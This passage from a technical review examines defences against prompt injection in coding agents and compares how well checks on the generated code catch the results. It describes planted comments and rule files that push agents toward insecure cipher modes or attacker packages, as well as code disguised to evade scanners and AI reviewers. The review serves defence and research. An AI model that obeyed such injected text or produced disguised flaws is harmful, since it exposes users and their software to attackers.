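Deleting comments also makes a model less useful to the programmer, because the model then has to guess what a function expects, which inputs are unsafe and why the code takes an odd approach. If an agent reads a copy without comments and then edits the original by matching text, the edit may fail or delete the comments for everyone who works on the code.

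No study here measured how deleting every comment affects harmless code, but CodeSentinel gives some idea of the effect of selective cleaning. Programs still compiled, but the share of exercises solved in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell by 6.2 percentage points. On RepoBench, a test of completion within whole projects, exact matches fell from 100% to 67.3%. No model completes every line exactly as a human did, so Cheng and colleagues probably compared outputs with the model's own outputs before cleaning. If so, cleaning changed about a third of the suggestions, though not necessarily for the worse.

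### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting leaves outside text in the prompt but makes its origin visible. Hines and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft introduced three versions of the method. The application can put markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it in a form such as Base64. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text. In their tests on GPT models, spotlighting lowered the success rate of generic injection from over 50% to below 2%. Nasr and colleagues later broke spotlighting and other defences with adaptive attacks.

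Marking can help with a comment that gives an order, such as to import a certain package. It probably helps much less with a comment that makes a false claim, such as that the library supports only ECB mode. The model can correctly classify the claim as outside information and still use it, because the assistant retrieved the comment to get outside information. NTBench offers some support for this, since its near-target attacks often worked despite a warning about untrusted material.

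The stronger versions of spotlighting are also awkward to use on code. Putting a special character between words disrupts the spacing that Python depends on, and the model has to remove the marks whenever it copies a line. This is a practical objection rather than a measured result. When Wu and colleagues included spotlighting as a comparison in their tests on coding agents, it hardly changed the refusal rate. However, the harmful requests in those tests came from the user, so there was no outside text to mark.

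### Training models to keep to the task

Other defences build the distinction into the model. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by source, with the system message above the user and the user above web pages and tool results. They trained it to follow lower-ranking instructions that agree with higher ones and ignore those that conflict, but to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results.

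StruQ, by Sizhe Chen and colleagues (2025), changes both the application and the model. The application separates the request from the outside data with reserved tokens, and it strips those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers train the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

SecAlign, from an overlapping group, adds a comparison. Each training example $x$ contains an injection and comes with two answers: a good one, $y_w$, that carries out the user's request, and a bad one, $y_l$, that obeys the injection. Training reduces the loss

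$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. SecAlign's developers report success rates below 10% even for attacks more sophisticated than those in training. Meta-SecAlign applies the method to larger open-weight models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

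The choice of bad answers matters a great deal for targeted injection. StruQ and SecAlign usually made the injection by taking an instruction from another random training example. If the user asks for a summary and the injection asks for a poem, the two answers differ in almost every word, and a model can learn to tell them apart by checking whether an answer is about the right subject. In the encryption helper, the good and bad answers would be the same function with a different mode argument, so both would pass that check.

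This is an inference about what the models learn, but it fits NTBench's finding that Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted unrelated targets far better than near-targets. None of the studies covered here ran a comparable test on StruQ or the original SecAlign. Cheng and colleagues list both as defences for ordinary text but do not measure them on code.

A developer could try training a model on pairs of programs that differ in one dangerous detail. The model would have to learn which details are dangerous, which is closer to learning secure programming than to learning whose instructions to follow. It would also have to keep following legitimate comments, or it would become a worse assistant.

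### When the channel outranks the defence

Rule files cause a more basic problem for all of these methods. If an application that uses StruQ's two sections puts the rule file in the instruction section, the model will obey the attacker's line about packages. If the application puts the file in the data section, the model will ignore that line, but it will also ignore the project's real rules about tests and naming, which makes the file useless.

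Ranking instructions by source doesn't solve this either. The user rarely says anything about packages, so the planted rule usually has no user instruction to conflict with, and the ranking makes no difference. OpenAI has worked on instruction ranking since 2024, yet GPT-5.5 still followed PackHallu's rule in most tasks.

The ranking helps when a higher-level instruction specifies the secure choice. If a company's system message allows only packages from an approved list, the planted rule contradicts it, and a well-trained model should reject the rule. This follows from how the ranking works, but nobody has tested it against PackHallu. The company would also have to think of the rule before the attack, and a list of approved packages would not stop a planted rule about cipher modes.

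### Limiting what the agent can do

Some defences assume that an injection may fool the model, and they limit the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the most thorough of these, CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the steps to take. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, such as an address in an email. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

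In CaMeL, an injected email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The email can still supply a false address, but CaMeL's policy can block a private file from being sent to an address from an untrusted source. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so better wording doesn't help the attacker get past it. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

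However, Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the content of a text, such as one that makes an assistant summarise an email wrongly. A targeted injection does the same thing to a program. Suppose an agent working on the encryption helper may read the project, write to its source folder and run tests without network access. Two comments are waiting in the library:

- One tells the agent to upload the customer records. The agent obeys, but the upload fails because it has no network access.
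- The other claims that the library works properly only in ECB mode. The agent writes the ECB argument into the source folder, as its permissions allow, and the tests pass.

A stricter policy that forbade the agent to write anything that depends on untrusted text would block nearly every useful line of code, because the agent has to read the library's untrusted text to call it correctly. Requiring the user to approve each of these lines would amount to having them review the whole program.

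*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* lets the model that reads untrusted text pass on only simple values, such as a number or one option from a fixed list, and never free text. This stops an attacker from injecting a command, but not from influencing which option the model picks. If a list of cipher modes includes ECB, which is insecure, the attacker only needs to get the model to select it. Leaving ECB off the list would prevent this, but whoever writes the list would have to know about the flaw already.

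Most coding agents use simpler controls, such as a sandbox or least privilege (giving the agent only the access its task requires). eWeek singles out set-ups that combine broad file and terminal access with network access, outside packages or stored credentials. It advises running agents under restricted accounts instead of giving them all of a developer's credentials.

These controls do carry over to one kind of targeted injection. An attacker's package does no harm until somebody installs it, and a sandbox can block installation from anywhere except an approved registry. In the Claude Code runs, the agent often returned to numpy when the malicious package was missing, so blocking installation would probably also change some of the finished programs. But nothing forced the agent to switch back, and in another run it told the user to install the package. If the user installs it outside the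 sandbox, the control only delays the attack.

### Checking where rule files come from

Models are supposed to obey rule files, so the best time to stop a malicious rule file is before the agent loads it. A team can treat rule files like source code by keeping them in version control, requiring a second person to approve changes, and copying a fixed version of any outside file instead of fetching the latest one. The agent can also compare each file's cryptographic hash, a short value that changes whenever the contents do, with the hash of the approved version.

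NVIDIA described an attack in which a library rewrote AGENTS.md during the build. A hash check should catch this if the agent checks the file again before reading it and the library can't change the stored hash. It doesn't help if the file was already malicious when the team approved it. Similarly, a digital signature shows who published a file but not whether the publisher is honest.

The outcome then depends on the reviewer. PackHallu's text is in plain English and has to name the attacker's package, so a careful reviewer can look that name up. When a rule replaces one package with another, the reviewer should ask who publishes the new one and why the project needs it. The editor should also display invisible characters, which Karliner found in doctored rule files for Copilot and Cursor. None of the studies measured how often people notice malicious rules, and a firm statement of project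 policy in a long file may not look odd to someone new to the project.

Review works less well for other channels, since a project may contain a handful of rule files but thousands of library comments.

### Security instructions in the system prompt

SkillShield adds a document of security rules, called a skill, to the agent's system prompt. Wu and colleagues have a language model write the skill in advance from a collection of known attacks or from records of an agent's failures. The skill lists warning signs such as particular commands and file paths, is at most 10,000 characters long, and stays in the prompt throughout the session. A fixed introduction tells the agent to refuse harmful requests completely.

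Wu and colleagues tested skills as a defence on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. Without a skill, six models carried out 67.4% of the harmful actions. A general skill covering all 27 types of action lowered this to 43.6% when written from known attacks and to 40.1% when written from failures. A separate skill for each type lowered it to 14.5% and 10.1% respectively, but the operator has to know in advance which type to expect. When they rephrased the requests with a persona, the models carried out 47.8% of the actions under the general skill written from failures. They chose these rewordings beforehand, so the test gives little evidence of how the skill would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

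The burden on honest users appears low, though Wu and colleagues measured only part of it. The general skill written from known attacks caused safety refusals on 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks, but they didn't check whether the agents could still complete those tasks. That omission matters because gpt-oss-120B, given the general skill written from failures, refused only 0.1% of harmful requests but failed to complete 92.5% of its attempts. The skill may have steered the model away from harm or just made the agent work less well.

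In RedCode, the harmful instructions are the user's own request, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions planted in project files. SkillShield's main response, refusal, would be wrong for targeted injection anyway, because the user has asked for an encryption function and the agent should write a secure one.

A different kind of skill, one that required a named secure mode for encryption and forbade packages outside an approved list, might help by creating the conflict that a ranking of instructions needs. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such rules would have to be specific. Skills of only 2,000 characters contained mostly general advice, which helped with obviously malicious requests but was not detailed enough for requests that resembled ordinary programming. Joining several specific skills and cutting the result to the normal length also worked better than having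 a model merge them into one document, letting through 26.5% of harmful actions rather than 36.2%.

A team can write specific rules for cipher modes, certificate checks and package names, where one sentence can state the right choice. Such rules are much less practical for HACKODE's buffer error, which depends on the details of one program.

### How the defences compare

| Defence | Generic injection | Targeted injection | Strength of evidence |
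|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Catch familiar wording, but adaptive attacks evade most of those tested | Missed 20–100% of PackHallu's rule files | Direct test, without an adaptive attacker |
| CodeSentinel | Looks for common override phrases, with no separate results | Cut success by about two-thirds across six mixed attacks | Direct but pooled; adaptive tests measured detection only |
| Removing all comments | Removes commands hidden in comments | Fails when the text is in strings, names or code | Direct tests of other hiding places, mostly on older models |
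| Spotlighting | Below 2% success in early tests, later broken by adaptive attacks | Probably weak against false information | Inference, with some support from NTBench |
| Instruction hierarchy | Helps when the injection conflicts with a higher instruction | Little help without a conflict, as with most rule files | Inference, consistent with PackHallu |
| StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | Low success in the developers' tests, less secure against adaptive attacks | Meta-SecAlign was much weaker against near-targets | Direct for Meta-SecAlign without adaptation, inferred for the others |
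| CaMeL | Blocks actions that break its policy, however the attack is worded | Doesn't protect the content of a permitted file | A limit its designers state, applied here to code |
| Sandboxing and least privilege | Limit the damage from a hijacked agent | Can block a package's installation, but not a weak line of code | Inference, with one observation from Claude Code |
| Rule-file provenance and review | Catch changes made after approval | The same, if the approved version was clean | Inference, with no test on human reviewers |
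| Security skills | Tested on harmful user requests, not on injection | Might help if they name the secure choice | Inference |

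## Checking the generated code instead of the input

A team can examine the program a coding assistant produces before running it, whereas an email agent that obeys a planted instruction may send money before anyone can review the action. Checking the code doesn't require finding the injected text, or even knowing that there was any. For example, a scanner with a rule against ECB mode will flag an encryption helper that uses it, whether the mode came from a doctored comment, a poisoned model or an ordinary mistake.

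Checking code when it is merged into the main project is too late if the agent has already run a command that deletes files. Fixing the flaw also does not remove the injected text, so an agent that has to repair the ECB call may read the same comment again and repeat the mistake.

The table shows which of the attacker's objectives each check can catch, judging from how the checks work.

| Objective | Scanner | Functional tests | Dependency controls | Model or human reviewer |
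|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cipher mode or old protocol | Yes, with the right rule | Rarely, because the code works | No | Yes, if the reviewer knows the setting is weak |
| Database query built from user input | Often | Rarely | No | Often |
| Missing permission or input check | Often has nothing to match | Only if somebody tests for it | No | Sometimes |
| Attacker's package | Rarely, because the import looks normal | No, if the package works like the original | Yes, unless somebody has approved it | Yes, if the reviewer looks up the name |
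| Command that deletes files | Yes, with the right rule | Possibly, by running it | No | Usually |

### Static analysis

Scanners are good at finding dangerous code, such as a database query assembled from strings. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Scanners therefore work much better on the cipher mode than on the flaws in XOXO, where the model left out a safety check.

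Each tool also misses some weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) set out to test for the 25 most dangerous types of weakness, but CodeQL covered only some of them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), Bandit missed two weaknesses in how programs hash data and passwords, which CodeQL or Bearer detected. Tran and colleagues ran Meta's scanner CodeShield on their poisoned model's output. It found 75% of the operating-system command injections but none of the flaws in input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. CodeQL, which has a rule for the input-validation flaw, had flagged it in most of the same model's completions.

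Buying more scanners may not fill the gaps. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers and found that they repeatedly target the same well-known problems, such as SQL injection and buffer overflows. Misconfigurations and supply-chain risks get much less attention. Only 11.8% of the analysers were claimed to have found at least one exploitable vulnerability.

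*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human judgments of generated code. The human reviewers labelled 39% of the samples vulnerable and 61% secure. Semgrep rated a similar share secure, 60%, but agreed with the reviewers on only 65% of individual samples. CodeQL agreed on 61%, the same rate as a tool that called every sample secure. It caught roughly a quarter to a third of the vulnerable samples, depending on which of the study's figures one uses.

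Programmers can also tell some scanners to ignore a line or a file by adding a standard comment. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found one AI-assisted tool that drops a finding when it sees such a comment, and another that skips a whole file if its changes contain a marker for machine-generated code. An attacker who can steer a model's output could try to make it add the marker along with the flaw. A team can prevent this by having the scanner ignore such comments unless a second person has approved them.

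### When the scanner is also the judge

Jenko and colleagues counted an INSEC attack as successful when CodeQL found the chosen weakness in the finished program. CodeQL, run with the same rules, would therefore flag every success they counted. This follows from how they defined success, so it isn't evidence that CodeQL would stop the attack in practice.

Jenko and colleagues themselves warn against that conclusion. They knew which weakness they had asked for and chose CodeQL rules to match it, but a defender has to check for every kind of weakness at once. They also cite research showing that teams seldom configure scanners well, and that the scanners provide poor explanations of their findings and little help with repairs.

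INSEC's results leave out weaknesses that CodeQL has no rule for or fails to recognise, so the true success rate could be higher than the published one. The manual check that found CodeQL 98% accurate looked at whether the reported vulnerabilities were real, so it doesn't measure how many CodeQL missed.

An attacker can exploit this gap by choosing a flaw that CodeQL can't detect. The attacker needs only a rule that recognises the flaw in short practice tasks, which is much easier to write than a general scanner. Jenko and colleagues expect attackers to write simple rules like those in INSEC's search to recognise new kinds of vulnerability.

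The same blind spots lead research on defences to overstate how safe code is. Tessa and colleagues re-examined PromSec, a method that revises prompts to get safer code. CodeQL rated 98.5% of the resulting programs secure, but only 15.5% passed all the analysers they used and the functional tests. That standard is strict, since a single false alarm fails a program, and part of the drop comes from programs that didn't work. Still, a clean report from one scanner is weak evidence that a program is safe.

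### Code disguised from scanners

The attacker can also choose a weakness that scanners normally catch and write it in an unusual way. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, a poisoning attack that uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code until scanners no longer flag it, while keeping the vulnerability. The versions used for poisoning got past the scanners Semgrep, CodeQL, Bandit, Snyk Code and SonarCloud. A model trained on this code then suggested the disguised flaw to its users.

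Further rewriting also made GPT-4 miss vulnerabilities in the code. Of 30 disguised vulnerabilities that GPT-4 missed, Llama 3 70B also missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. When GPT-4 did flag code, it was often because of a suspicious-looking operation rather than a flaw. It flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used one common Python function, and 13 of 20 that decoded harmless text.

CodeBreaker plants its disguised code during training, so its results don't show that injected text could make a clean model write the same code. Jenko and colleagues leave that question to future research. An attack like CodePoisonRAG, which gives the model an example containing the flaw, seems most likely to work because the model would only have to copy the disguised code.

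Newer models are better at this kind of review. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) found that GPT-5 could identify some of the disguised code that had fooled GPT-4. The improvement may not last, because an attacker can also use a newer model to write the disguise. Another way to check the code is to run the program and attack it. Disguising the code doesn't remove the vulnerability, so the right attack will succeed however the source looks.

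### Functional tests

A functional test checks that a program does what its users want, so the encryption helper passes even when it uses the insecure ECB mode. Functional tests catch clumsy attacks that break the program. They may also catch a destructive command by running it, so they should preferably run on a disposable machine.

Even without an attacker, coding agents often write code that works but is vulnerable. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) used a benchmark of 186 Python tasks with separate functional and security tests. OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93.01% of tasks (173) and the security tests on 28.49% (53). A team relying only on functional tests would therefore have accepted at least 120 patches that failed the security tests.

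An attacker can aim for this outcome. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) studied attacks on three agents that fix bugs, and measured success in two ways. The ordinary attack success rate is the share of all patches that introduce a vulnerability. The other measure counts only patches that also fix the bug:

$$\text{Correct ASR} = \frac{\text{patches that fix the bug and contain a vulnerability}}{\text{patches that fix the bug}} .$$

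Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 fix the bug. If 30 patches are vulnerable and 24 of those fix the bug, the ordinary rate is 30% and the correct ASR is 24/60, or 40%. The second figure is the relevant one for a team that merges only working patches. The tests rejected six vulnerable patches and 34 harmless ones, so an accepted patch is more likely to be vulnerable than one picked at random from all 100.

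The study counted a patch as vulnerable only if other code called the vulnerable function, since a flaw that never runs does no harm. It used Bandit to find the vulnerabilities, so its figures have the same problem as INSEC's. Bandit would flag every counted case, and the figures omit any flaws that Bandit can't detect.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example of an agent that had to fix code that passed input to the system's command line. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the original dangerous call. To a reviewer skimming the changes, this would look like a security fix.

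Functional tests can also miss functional errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for coding agents. The scores of the top 30 agents fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, because many patches that had passed the original tests did not correctly solve their tasks.

### Dependency controls

Package substitution, PackHallu's objective, is hard for both scanners and functional tests to catch, because the program works and its import line looks normal.

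An allowlist handles this much better. It lists the packages a project may use, and the installer or build server blocks any other package, whether the name came from a rule file, a web answer, a model hallucination or a typo. Rewording the injected text doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't process that text.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a cryptographic hash of its contents. If the build installs strictly from the lockfile, a program that imports anything else will fail. However, the usual command for installing a package also adds it to the lockfile. An agent with permission to run that command could install the attacker's package, and the lockfile would still appear to be in order. Someone on the team therefore has to approve every new entry.

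It helps to enforce the rule on the build server as well as in the agent's sandbox. If a user installs the malicious package outside the sandbox, it can do damage on their machine, but the build server will still keep it out of the finished product.

The person who approves new packages can make mistakes. The reassuring package names that worked well against models in ImportSnare might also persuade a busy approver.

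### Model reviewers

A second model can check the generated code for flaws that no scanner rule covers. Comments can steer the model that writes the code, so they might also mislead the one that reviews it.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested whether comments can mislead models that review code. He took 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java and changed only the comments. In the main attack, he wrote, for example, that a security team had already audited the code. He then asked eight models to find the vulnerability in each program.

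| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the changes, including those for the two models not shown, was statistically significant. Thornton's explanation is that a comment can directly shape code that hasn't been written yet, whereas a reviewer can compare the comment with existing code. This is a good reason to expect review to be more robust than generation.

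Some individual failures don't show in the averages. Under the misleading comments, the three open-weight models missed 34 flaws they had found before, but found 40 they had previously missed. Each model reviewed each version once, so much of this may be chance. The five commercial models missed 14 flaws they had found without comments. When the prompt included a warning to treat comments as untrusted, that number fell to four.

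Thornton also used fixed comments, whereas a real attacker could search for wording that fools a particular reviewer. His programs were at most about 60 lines long, and he didn't measure false alarms.

Other studies found reviewers easier to mislead. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* reports that a planted safety comment made the tool RepoAudit drop a real vulnerability in one of three runs. The paper's comparison with Thornton's results suggests that text targeting how the tool parses the model's answer was more effective than text arguing that the code was safe. The paper also cites work that hijacked AI review agents, including Claude Code Security Review, by planting instructions in the material under review.

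Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory, in the scripts that Cloudflare found in March. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) then tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts with misleading text added. SecurityBrief Asia's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that success depended less on blunt commands than on factors such as the ratio of deceptive comments to code. Thornton's short programs may not have shown this effect.

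Giving a reviewer a scanner's findings to confirm or reject can help it. In Thornton's tests, this raised detection on four commercial models from 92–94% to about 97%, the best result of any defence he tried. The improvement is probably overstated, because he had checked beforehand that scanners could detect every flaw in the set, which made the hints unusually good. He also counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a relevant keyword, which the hint itself could supply.

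Removing the comments before review helped some models and hurt others, with DeepSeek Chat's detection rate falling from 93% to 89%. Codex Security takes the less drastic approach of treating all text in a repository as data and dismissing a finding only on evidence from the source code.

### Human reviewers

The first human reviewer is usually the programmer who asked for the code. In Yan and colleagues' user study, ten programmers built a small web application with suggestions from a model poisoned by CodeBreaker. The suggestions contained two planted flaws. Nine participants accepted at least one flawed suggestion unchanged, and the tenth edited both slightly without removing the flaws. Both flaws ended up in all ten programs, although six participants had experience in security.

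Ten people are too few to estimate a general rate, and the researchers hid the study's purpose so that participants would behave normally. But telling developers about security may not help much. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security-related programming tasks with and without Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess security. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it, and many didn't realise that theirs was insecure.

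In both studies, people judged code they were using themselves. Neither study tested review by a colleague, who might do better, especially with a specific question to answer, such as who publishes a new package or why the program turns off a certificate check.

### Combining the checks

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* applies four checks in turn. The first two test whether a patch has valid syntax and works. The third rejects patches in which Bandit finds a severe weakness. The last adds up points for warning signs, subtracts up to ten for safe coding practices, and flags any patch that reaches 15. An attacker might be able to exploit the subtraction. A patch with 24 points for warning signs would drop to 14 and would not be flagged if it also contained five safe practices, even ones unrelated to the flaw.

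To see what several checks could achieve together, suppose that 1,000 generated programs contain a planted flaw and all of them pass their functional tests. A scanner catches 60% of the flaws, a model reviewer 80% and a human reviewer 30%. These rates are assumptions. If the checks miss flaws independently of one another, the number that gets past all three is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 = 56 .$$

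But the checks are unlikely to be independent, because a flaw that is hard for one to see is often hard for the others. Suppose half the flaws are familiar, such as a weak cipher mode, and half are unusual, such as a missing permission check in one particular program. The average catch rates stay the same:

| | 500 familiar flaws | 500 unusual flaws | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner catches | 95% | 25% | 60% |
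| Model reviewer catches | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Human reviewer catches | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Flaws that all three miss | Fewer than 1 | 114 | 114 |

The overlapping blind spots raise the number of missed flaws from 56 to 114. An attacker who knows this would plant only unusual flaws, and 228 out of 1,000 would get through. If the scanner had no rule for the chosen flaw, 304 would get through.

Adding another check helps most if it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest combining static analysis with monitoring the running program, partly because scanners raise many false alarms. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes FALCON, a tool that attacks the code an agent has changed, verifies any violation it finds, and returns the evidence to the agent for up to five rounds of repair. FALCON improved security in every reported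 configuration and largely preserved functionality. In these tests, though, the same model wrote the code, attacked it and verified the results, so a weakness the model fails to recognize could pass through all three stages.
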